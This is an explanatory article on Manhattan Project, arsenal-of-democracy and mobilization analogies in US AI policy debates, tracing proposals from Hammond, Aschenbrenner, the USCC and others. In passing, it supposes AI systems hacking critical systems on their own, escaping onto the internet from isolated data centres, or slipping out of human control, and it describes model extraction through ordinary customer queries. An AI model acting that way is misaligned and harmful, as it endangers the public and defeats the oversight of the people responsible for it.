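# Second World War analogies in the AI race: the Manhattan Project, the arsenal of democracy and wartime mobilization

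## The wartime events and how an analogy works as an argument

Since 2023, officials, strategists and technology companies in the United States have often defended artificial intelligence (AI) policies by comparing the present with the Second World War, mostly in one of three ways. Some call for a new Manhattan Project, after the secret government programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Some want the country to be an "arsenal of democracy" again, President Franklin Roosevelt's phrase of December 1940 for the United States as weapons supplier to countries fighting the Axis powers (Germany, Italy and Japan). Others point to mobilization, the conversion of an economy to war production under government direction. They usually see China as the rival, and the goal is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly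 all cognitive work.

The Manhattan Project, the arsenal of democracy and wartime mobilization were different undertakings, though they are easy to confuse because they happened during the same war and under the same president. Copying one would give a government a quite different AI policy from copying another.

### The Manhattan Project

The bomb project grew out of fear of Germany. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split in two when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon worked out that each split might release more neutrons and set off further splits, a chain reaction that could drive a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, warning that such bombs were conceivable and that he believed Germany was backing the research. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an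 official history from the US Department of Energy, puts the first federal spending at $6,000, in February 1940.

A British report that reached Washington in July 1941 sped up the work. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and in January 1942 Roosevelt gave his approval in a one-line note. By the spring, Gosling writes, the scientists had a clear goal and plenty of money but too little time, and they feared that Germany was ahead.

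The hard part of the Manhattan Project was making the explosive. Uranium-235 is only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. The alternative was plutonium, which had to be made in reactors that did not yet exist. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four methods to choose from, three for separating uranium and one for producing plutonium. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. Pursuing several technical routes at once is central to what people mean by a crash programme, a project that spends heavily to reach a fixed goal quickly.

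The Manhattan Project's haste caused technical problems. Project leaders dropped one method, the centrifuge, in November 1942 and went straight to full-scale plants for the other three, skipping the pilot plants in which engineers would normally find faults. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, the magnet coils shorted out, and the project's commander shut down the first production unit in December 1943. No single enrichment process could produce enough bomb-grade uranium in time. By early 1945, engineers were using three in combination, including one that the government's advisers had set aside in 1940.

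Civilian scientists ran the work until the summer of 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers joined, partly for secrecy and partly for its construction experience. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name, and in September it put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in command. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. Groves relied on private contractors such as the chemical company DuPont, which handled plutonium production. The main sites were Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons.

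The project's size is usually described by two figures, its peak workforce and its spending. The Department of Energy gives a peak of 130,000 workers and spending of $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 in the project's personnel records, in June 1944. Because many workers stayed only briefly (construction crews at Hanford turned over at about 20 per cent a month), he estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. In a comment beneath Wellerstein's article, a reader copied out the project's monthly accounts from an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. They show spending of about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, and reach $2.19 billion only at the end of 1946. On either figure, the bomb accounted for less than 1 per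 cent of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war.

The project was also so secret that many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Secrecy suited Groves because, as long as the White House backed him, he got the money and could make decisions without the usual political bargaining. Soviet intelligence still had a source inside Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

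Oppenheimer's team tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, having made little progress toward a bomb, so the United States used the weapon against Japan. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. In Hiroshima alone, about 140,000 people had died by the end of the year. Japan surrendered within days of the second attack. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted until the first Soviet test in 1949.

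### The arsenal of democracy and mobilization

Roosevelt's phrase "arsenal of democracy" dates from before the Army took over the bomb project and before the United States entered the war. France had fallen and Britain was still fighting. In the broadcast printed as *Radio Address Delivered by President Roosevelt From Washington, December 29, 1940*, Roosevelt told Americans that if Britain were defeated, the Axis would control the seas around them, and that the best way to stay out of the war was to arm the countries already fighting it. "We must be the great arsenal of democracy," he said. He also said plainly that he had no intention of sending an army.

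Congress gave the idea legal force with the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941. The Act allowed Roosevelt to "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" war supplies to any country whose defence he judged vital to that of the United States. Britain was the first large recipient, and China and the Soviet Union followed.

In the same speech, Roosevelt also called for industrial mobilization. He said that makers of watches, cash registers, sewing machines and lawn mowers were already producing fuses, shells, pistols and tanks. He wanted the country to give up "business as usual", and consumer goods would have to give way where they competed with defence for machines or raw materials. Nine days earlier he had announced the Office of Production Management to direct this effort. It started work in January 1941 under William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors,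 and the union leader Sidney Hillman, but its powers were weak. After Pearl Harbor Roosevelt replaced it with the War Production Board, which could ration steel, copper and aluminium among factories and forbid a company to make its peacetime product. Civilian car production stopped in February 1942, and the car plants switched to war work, much of it in factories that the government paid for.

The three efforts had less in common than their shared place in American memory suggests. The Manhattan Project had one product, one customer and a definite end point. Lend-Lease was public from the start, covered everything from food to bombers, and succeeded only if other countries' forces used the supplies well. Mobilization reached nearly every factory in the country and had no end point before the war itself ended. The Manhattan Project was large, but it took less than 1 per cent of war spending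 and did not convert the economy. The methods also differed. A secret laboratory withholds its results (British scientists worked at the project's sites, but the United States and Britain kept out the Soviet Union, their ally), while an arsenal exists to supply its products to others. Someone could reasonably want the United States to sell AI systems to its allies but not to have a secret AI laboratory.

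### How a historical analogy argues

A historical analogy has a past case, some claimed similarities between that case and the present, and a lesson that the speaker applies to the present. The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* that all such reasoning rests on the intuition that two situations with substantial parallels are likely to have more. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong expressed the reasoning as a formula, AX:BX::AY:BY. If a past event A and a present event B share a feature X, and A also had a feature Y, then B will have Y too.

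The formula fits one of Khong's examples, the comparison of Vietnam to Munich. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a larger war followed. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself in 1965, when he was deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." Here X is an aggressor making demands, and Y is the larger war that results from giving in. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, kept telling Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich. Khong considers the note a case of a leader applying the wrong lesson.

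The formula doesn't explain why Y should follow from X. Two events can share a dozen features that had nothing to do with how the first one turned out. An analogy therefore also needs an explanation of the past case, and that explanation can be wrong even if every likeness is real. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes a process in which an event happens, people explain it, some of them draw a lesson from the explanation, and others apply the lesson to a new case. It adds that people who have succeeded tend to play down luck and credit their own skill, so a lesson drawn from a victory may understate the role of luck.

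Critics also can't refute an analogy merely by finding a difference, because there always is one. *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*, from the United States Institute of Peace, quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. A difference weakens an analogy only when it bears on why the past case turned out as it did. For example, the bomb was made of metal and AI runs on software, but that difference alone doesn't weaken the comparison.

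Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued that leaders use analogies to make decisions, and not only, as another view holds, to sell decisions they have made for other reasons. In his account, an analogy helps a leader define the situation, judge what is at stake and see what to do about it, and then judge whether the proposed action will succeed, whether it is right and what dangers it carries. For example, an official who says that AI needs a Manhattan Project describes a race, implies that national survival is at stake, proposes a state programme and suggests that it will work.

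Khong drew his evidence from the Vietnam decision. Johnson's advisers had options ranging from withdrawal to massive bombing, and Johnson chose gradual escalation. A general wish to contain communism explains why he intervened but not why he escalated gradually. *Analogies at War* attributes that choice to the analogy with the Korean War, where American intervention had saved the South but China had come in on the other side. Officials who had Korea in mind wanted to intervene, but without provoking China. To show that the comparison guided them and was not just for the public, Khong looked for officials using it repeatedly and in private.

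The decoration view still has support. Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past* argues that since the start of the "War on Terror" politicians have increasingly picked analogies to serve an ideology, and less to help them make rational decisions. Each account is probably true of some people. Most of the available writing on AI is public advocacy, which is the weakest kind of evidence for telling which account applies. But whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on its author's motive.

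The standard advice for testing an analogy comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. Neustadt was a political scientist who had advised three presidents, according to Small Wars Journal, and May was a historian. They had seen officials make hasty decisions based on half-remembered precedents, and they wanted to slow them down. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarizes their method. Officials first list what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone offers an analogy, they write down how it resembles the present and how it differs. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who could not name at least three similarities and three differences needed to discuss the analogy further. Officials also ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

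Their best case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Pearl Harbor, and once they had examined the comparison, it helped turn Kennedy against a sudden attack. The advisers also tried comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped them.

The first of the two exercises also works for the bomb project. At the end of 1942 Groves and his colleagues knew that a chain reaction was possible, because Enrico Fermi had produced one in Chicago on 2 December. They did not yet know which method would yield enough explosive, or whether the war would last long enough for a bomb to matter. They presumed that Germany was ahead.

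### The premises of one argument

The most common version of the comparison is "The United States won the race for the bomb by running a crash programme, so it should run one for AI." Getting from the first half of that sentence to the second takes at least eight premises. Speakers leave most of them unsaid, which makes the argument sound like a single step.

1. The wartime United States was in a real race: a rival was pursuing the bomb and could have got it first.
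2. The crash programme is the reason the United States got the bomb first.
3. Getting the bomb first was worth the cost, including what came afterwards.
4. AI has a finish line, as the bomb had: a definite product, such as AGI, that people would recognize when they reached it.
5. A rival is racing for that same product now.
6. The country that reaches it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
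7. A crash programme under the government would get the United States there sooner than it would get there otherwise.
8. The dangers that the programme creates are smaller than the danger of coming second.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the 1940s, and historians can check them against the archives. Premises 4 to 6 are the claimed similarities between that period and the AI race, and premises 7 and 8 apply the lesson of the 1940s to AI.

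Several premises need more care than their wording suggests. Premise 1 says that there was a race, which is a stronger claim than saying that Americans feared one. The fear alone could justify Roosevelt's decision, but the United States could not have won a race that did not exist. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so it has rival explanations. The United States also had an ocean on either side, industry out of reach of enemy bombers, refugee physicists and a British report to start from. Premise 6 has a strong form, in which the winner gains a decisive military advantage (a lead large enough for one state to overpower its rivals without serious resistance), and weaker forms that would justify much less. Premise 7 compares a government programme with what private companies would do without it. The dangers in premise 8 include accidents, loss of control over the AI itself, a rival that reacts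 by racing harder or attacking, and a great deal of power in a few hands.

Not all eight premises depend on the war, and someone could argue for premises 4 to 8 without mentioning it. The Manhattan Project mainly supports premise 7, because a government set a hard technical goal, spent whatever was needed and reached it in under three years from full approval. That support depends on premise 2. If something other than the crash programme explains the result, the precedent gives much less reason to expect the same method to work again, even if an AI programme is a good idea on other grounds.

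The other two comparisons need different premises. The arsenal of democracy analogy assumes that allies want American AI systems and that their use of those systems makes the United States safer. It does not need premise 4, because it does not require a finish line. The mobilization analogy assumes that the side with more factories, electricity and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) will come out ahead, and that the government can increase these faster than the market would.

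## The case for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

In 2023, people mostly invoked the Manhattan Project in AI debates to talk about danger. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, released that July, shows the Los Alamos scientists testing the first bomb even though they could not entirely rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Some commentators noted that AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from their own work much higher. That May, Politico and Salon had each published a call for a new Manhattan Project to make AI safe.

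### A project for safety

Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) argued for concentrating talent as the United States had during the war. It proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would bring together the best minds of a generation to work out how to build safe AI before anyone built AGI.

The Politico proposal, by the economist Samuel Hammond, was more detailed. As he explained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the government would compel the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The government would build its own data centres, some of them cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous model could not get onto the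 internet. It would also train models for its own departments and let outside scientists study large models.

Hammond sorted AI work into three tiers, much as regulators do with biology laboratories. Companies could work freely with existing models. Those building a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's secure data centres.

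Those largest runs make the plan bolder than its title suggests. Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially, including some it had reason to think dangerous, because it could not otherwise learn what such models could do years before the market produced them. He thought the cost was small. The highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, compared with about $24 billion in today's money for the whole Manhattan Project. He accepted some risk that a run would produce a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, and preferred to discover this under controlled conditions.

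Hammond used the comparison to explain why he disagreed with others worried about AI safety who wanted a pause. He wrote that the wartime scientists set out to master atomic weapons, not to slow their development. He concluded from the war that the work should move quickly, with the government paying for what the market would not.

The same phrase could therefore describe projects with different aims. The former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people were asking about an AI Manhattan Project, whether to advance the technology or to keep it within safe limits.

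### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a project to build AGI itself. In *The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he forecast that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to happen roughly like this:

1. Companies keep training models with more compute, and the models keep improving. By 2025 or 2026 they outdo people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028 AI agents start to automate software engineering on a wide scale.
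2. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is near. A frightening demonstration helps to persuade them, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself or helps a novice make a bioweapon.
3. Investigators discover that Chinese spies have got into the leading AI companies, which causes an uproar in Congress.
4. Around 2026 or 2027 fear takes hold in Washington, and officials ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project.
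5. The government takes control. The companies more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner modelled this on the years 1939 to 1941. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, saw early that a bomb was possible, but colleagues mocked his appeals for secrecy. New results persuaded more scientists, and the government acted once most of them thought a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner points out that Enrico Fermi waited months for his $6,000, that officials then ignored the British report for months more, and that Szilard thought their slowness had lost at least a year. He expects Washington to be just as late and clumsy with AI.

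Aschenbrenner still wants the government in charge, mainly to prevent theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and he doubts that a private company could protect them once China's intelligence services made stealing them their first priority. Protecting them would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physically guarded data centres, with help from American intelligence agencies. He also thinks that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. American laws, courts and military norms have restrained the government for centuries, he argues, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thinks government control would also help with safety, because a country with a secure lead could delay a training run by three months to check that a model was under control,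 whereas competing companies would struggle to agree on a delay.

Aschenbrenner's argument for a Manhattan Project depends less on speed than the name suggests. He admires private industry and says he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in technology, but the lesson he draws from the war is state control, chiefly for the sake of secrecy. He therefore has to show that a government programme would keep what it built from rivals, but not that it would reach AGI sooner than companies would. The wartime record only partly supports that claim about secrecy, since Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside an Army-run laboratory.

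He also expects government control to stop short of outright nationalization, though he does not rule it out. He imagines a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would have a role, and the Senate might confirm the project's leaders, because during the war even the vice president did not know about the bomb. Allies would join under an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

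### Whether a takeover is inevitable

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied in July 2024. He accepted that spending on AI would keep growing and be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he argued that this did not imply a state takeover, because the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms developed and spread it, and the government is mostly just another customer. Steel, explosives and computing are similar cases.

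Tabarrok argues that a government only has to guard the last few steps of production. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with both still can't build one without the right engineers and blueprints. He considers nuclear weapons an outlier because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

The disagreement is mainly about how close a finished AI model is to a weapon. If an army has to add a lot of tools, secret data and specialist knowledge before a model is of much use, the government can restrict access to those additions and leave the model on the open market. Tabarrok supports this point with Aschenbrenner's own argument that a lack of context is one of the main things holding chatbots back.

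Aschenbrenner already replies to this in his essay. He puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons, not the internet, and adds that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which private companies developed after the government had built the first reactors. Theft also works differently, because a spy who steals the plans of a power station still has to build it, while stolen model weights will run on any large enough collection of chips.

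That is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but it doesn't make a takeover inevitable, because a company could accept government guards and vetting and still own its models. Aschenbrenner's defence-contractor arrangement is fairly close to that, so the two men differ less about what the government should do than the phrase "Manhattan Project" implies.

### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so he may still be right, and the early steps have come roughly on time. AI agents now do much of the programming at the leading companies. There is also plenty of alarm. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the heads of the main AI developers were warning of catastrophic risk and that their warnings should end any debate about whether the government needs to act.

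Espionage has become a public issue, though in a somewhat different form from the one Aschenbrenner described. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a House hearing in June at which witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened China, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means asking a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers, which a rival can do through ordinary customer accounts. Moving researchers to a guarded site would not stop this unless the government also took the models off the market.

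By December 2026 no such project had begun, and the leading laboratories were still separate private companies. Baird described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role, and the worried executives were asking for regulation and a slowdown rather than a crash programme. Over the summer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a bipartisan bill raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) did consider government shareholdings, but in connection with how the country might share the wealth from AI.

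Aschenbrenner expected fear to lead to a Manhattan Project, but so far it has mostly led to proposals to inspect AI companies or slow them down. Baird, who wants a bipartisan commission, looks not to the Manhattan Project but to the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The recommendation to Congress

The idea of a state AGI project reached Congress five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. The USCC asked Congress to establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

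The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. They also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first.

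Their definition of AGI is imprecise for the goal of a race. AGI would be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first test but not the second, so Congress could not have told from this wording when the programme had finished.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained his reasons in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024). He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was "racing towards AGI". The recommendation offered no evidence for the second claim. Helberg also called energy a significant bottleneck and suggested faster permits for data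 centres. Faster permits would help companies build, but they are very different from the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory under an Army general.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, argued mainly from the danger of coming second. If China reached AGI first, he said in remarks printed by The Washington Times (2024), the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". The lesson he drew from the war was to move fast, and he thought contracts were the way to do it. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both worked through contracts with industry. DuPont and other companies did run the wartime plants, but the government owned those plants and everything they made, and the commission did not say who would own an AGI.

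A writer in the Las Vegas Review-Journal agreed that the country needed a Manhattan Project but wanted it to prioritize alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The writer argued that the project should pursue several ambitious lines of research at once, as the wartime scientists did when they tried four ways of making bomb material.

### The questions the commission left out

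Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, published his objections the same week in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He found that the nearly 800-page report mentioned AGI and the Manhattan Project only in the recommendation, even though it had a detailed section on AI competition with China. He guessed that some commissioners had inserted the text to see how people would react.

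Ball thought the proposal was much bigger than its few lines suggested. A DX rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, for computing time in existing data centres and for electrical transformers. The rating would not let the government seize private property, but in Ball's view it would come close to giving the government command over whatever parts of the economy the project needed.

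He then said the commission should have asked whether AGI is a weapon at all, or is more like electricity and computers, which every army depends on without thinking of them as arms. If it is like electricity, a Manhattan Project is an odd way to organize it. He also asked who would lead the project, whether the government would merge the companies, which of their competing technical approaches it would choose, whether foreign researchers could take part and whether the public would ever get to use the result. He doubted that the United States would win a race between governments, since China has more spare electricity and its government could order the country's chips gathered in one place.

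Ball suspected that the next generation of large models would disappoint and that $100 billion data centres might prove unnecessary. That doubt has lost most of its force, because companies kept spending and the models kept improving quickly. But the companies' success makes it harder for the commission to answer another of his questions, which is what the government would add. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the commission's plan as centralized and state-led, but also shows industry moving ahead quickly without it, with Elon Musk's xAI building gigawatt-scale power and huge data centres around Memphis.

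The commissioners answered only a few of these points. Kuiken told Axios that they had more or less left the design to the executive branch. Asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks and said that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That answer doesn't address whether a race would make an accident more likely.

### Security before speed

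*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is a much fuller attempt to describe what a project would involve. Harris and Harris spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The main lesson they draw from wartime is the need for security, which they put ahead of speed.

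Their argument starts from the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, the United States has no real lead, because each advance may reach China's armed forces before America's, since American agencies may not spy on American companies. They describe a scenario that some of their interviewees considered quite possible, in which a laboratory gets close to superintelligence and China steals what it needs, sabotages the laboratory and finishes the work itself. Building faster would then just give China more to steal. In their view, the project should first delay China's progress and secure the laboratories, and only then push towards a superintelligence that people can control.

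Much of this is hard to check because the sources are anonymous and the authors blacked out many passages. They do cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. Those cases show that spying happens, but not that every laboratory is compromised.

Harris and Harris also depart from the wartime model on secrecy. Groves could conceal whole towns, but everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence data centre would use too much electricity to hide, so China would know about the project from the beginning and would try to disrupt it. The project could at best conceal its methods and weights, and they think even this would require new data centres, because the researchers they knew of had concluded that existing ones could not be made secure enough. Harris and Harris say attackers with $20,000 could disable a multibillion-dollar site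 for six months.

They answer some of Ball's questions about ownership. The Energy Department would probably oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, thought officials would manage the project's daily work badly. Companies would therefore do the technical work in a public-private partnership, and the government would supervise them and oversee security and the chain of command.

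Cost supports the same conclusion. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost more. The government paid for the entire Manhattan Project, but Harris and Harris propose that private investors keep funding AI development and earn a return on whatever the project can safely sell. Taxpayers would fund the security, control and oversight that investors have little reason to pay for.

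Harris and Harris are also more worried than the commission was about who would hold the power. A small, secret group in charge of a superintelligence could escape democratic control, so they want several people to approve major decisions, whistleblower protections, direct contact between overseers and researchers, and the ability to halt the work. They also want to keep the option of not building superintelligence if nobody can control it. Still, their plan includes offensive operations against Chinese AI projects from the first day, which they admit could escalate. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reported that Schmidt and two co-authors had warned a month before the Harris report that a Manhattan Project approach could backfire. Harris and Harris reply that private companies racing towards superintelligence would provoke China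 anyway.

### What Congress did

By December 2026 Congress had neither established nor funded the programme the commission recommended. When Kuiken and his fellow commissioner Randall Schriver spoke to Axios in February 2025, Congress was busy with a budget bill, and they still hoped for legislation later. The nearest thing to a national project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025 and applies AI to science.

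The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's priorities also changed. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that it also asked for a large initiative centred on quantum technology. The commission's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but emphasized a different danger, that China was gathering data by using AI throughout its factories and might gain an advantage that way despite limits on its training compute. A country can't win that kind of contest by being first to build one system.

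Helberg has since joined the State Department. Lonsdale says in *Jacob Helberg on Pax Silica & the New Global Order* that Helberg works there on supply chains and partnerships with other countries. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of November 2026 groups its recommendations under five headings, none of which is a state project to build AGI. The first is to build an American alternative to China's cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download. The American model would have to be just as easy to get, so a secret laboratory could not supply it.

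## The Manhattan Project comparison in the Energy Department and Congress

Congress did not adopt the commission's AGI programme, but officials took up the phrase "Manhattan Project", especially at the Energy Department. The department has some claim to the phrase because it descends from the agency that took over the bomb plants after the war, and it still owns the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Its officials have compared AI with the bomb project since early 2025, mostly when asking for things other than a crash programme to build AGI.

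### Wright's new Manhattan Project

On 28 February 2025, three months after the commission's report, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, where wartime plants enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, and said AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world within several years. He appeared with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee that drafts the department's budget.

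The visit coincided with a one-day event where more than 1,000 government scientists tried out companies' AI models on research problems. In the Department of Energy's official statement, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance". He called the day's work between the laboratories and the companies an important step. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee said that winning would take computing power and energy, and that his state had both.

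Wright made the comparison again on 10 June, while defending his budget before a House subcommittee. "The next Manhattan Project is clearly AI," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Wright Testifies Before House Energy Subcommittee on FY2026 Budget Request* (2025). He wanted to expand the energy supply with coal, oil, gas and small nuclear reactors, and to have the national laboratories concentrate on major breakthroughs. He argued that the department had a significant role in AI, partly because it ran four of the world's top ten supercomputers.

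Worrying about electricity has a wartime precedent. The Army chose Oak Ridge partly for its hydroelectric power, because separating uranium took a great deal of electricity. But hardly anything else in Wright's testimony resembles the methods of the bomb project. The department described the budget as bringing its non-defence spending to the "most disciplined level since 2017", and Wright reported that he had cancelled 24 projects worth more than $3.7 billion.

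Khong thinks leaders use analogies to choose a policy. If Wright had reasoned from the Manhattan Project in that way, he would probably have asked for something like a crash programme. In the same testimony, he also justified more energy production on grounds of prosperity and security. The comparison seems to have given him one more reason for a policy he already had.

### Competing analogies in the House

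Two weeks later the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI, and its members did not agree on a historical precedent. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, opens by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and says that the country is in a new Cold War. A colleague, whom Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* identifies as Zach Nunn, a Republican from Iowa, agreed about the Cold War but called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". One of the witnesses, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, instead compared DeepSeek, the Chinese AI model, to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked Americans into spending more on science.

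Moolenaar's choice suited his aim of keeping advanced chips from China, because the United States spent much of the Cold War trying to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. He was promoting a bill that would require sellers to verify where their chips were. The Manhattan Project is a precedent for building a technology, so it gives less support to a policy of keeping one from a rival.

Nunn wanted to build, but not in the way Groves had. He called for an effort by the whole nation and said that neither the government nor taxpayers could do the job alone. His example was Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that President Trump had announced but private companies are funding.

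Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, made the fullest version of the argument. He wanted the country to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He said that the United States had raced Nazi Germany for the bomb, that it was now racing China for superintelligence, and that the winner would probably be the superpower of the century. These are three of the premises that most speakers leave out. Torres then asked a witness whether the analogy was false.

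The witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark answered that the comparison was partly a "dis-analogy", because private companies had created the most advanced AI and were still building it, so the government would not be starting from the same place. He thought the wartime project was right to keep the essential resources inside the United States. For AI those are energy and computing power, and he expected the most powerful systems to need the full protection of American security agencies. His answer suited Anthropic's interests, since the company would benefit from cheap power and government protection and would lose a great deal if the state took over the field. But he was right that private companies build the most advanced models.

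Torres then used the comparison to criticize the administration's energy policy. He said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50, and that the budget bill then before Congress would nearly abolish the tax credits for clean energy. Clark estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. Two weeks earlier, Wright had invoked the Manhattan Project while boasting of taking money away from clean energy. The history of the bomb can't settle whether to build solar farms or gas plants.

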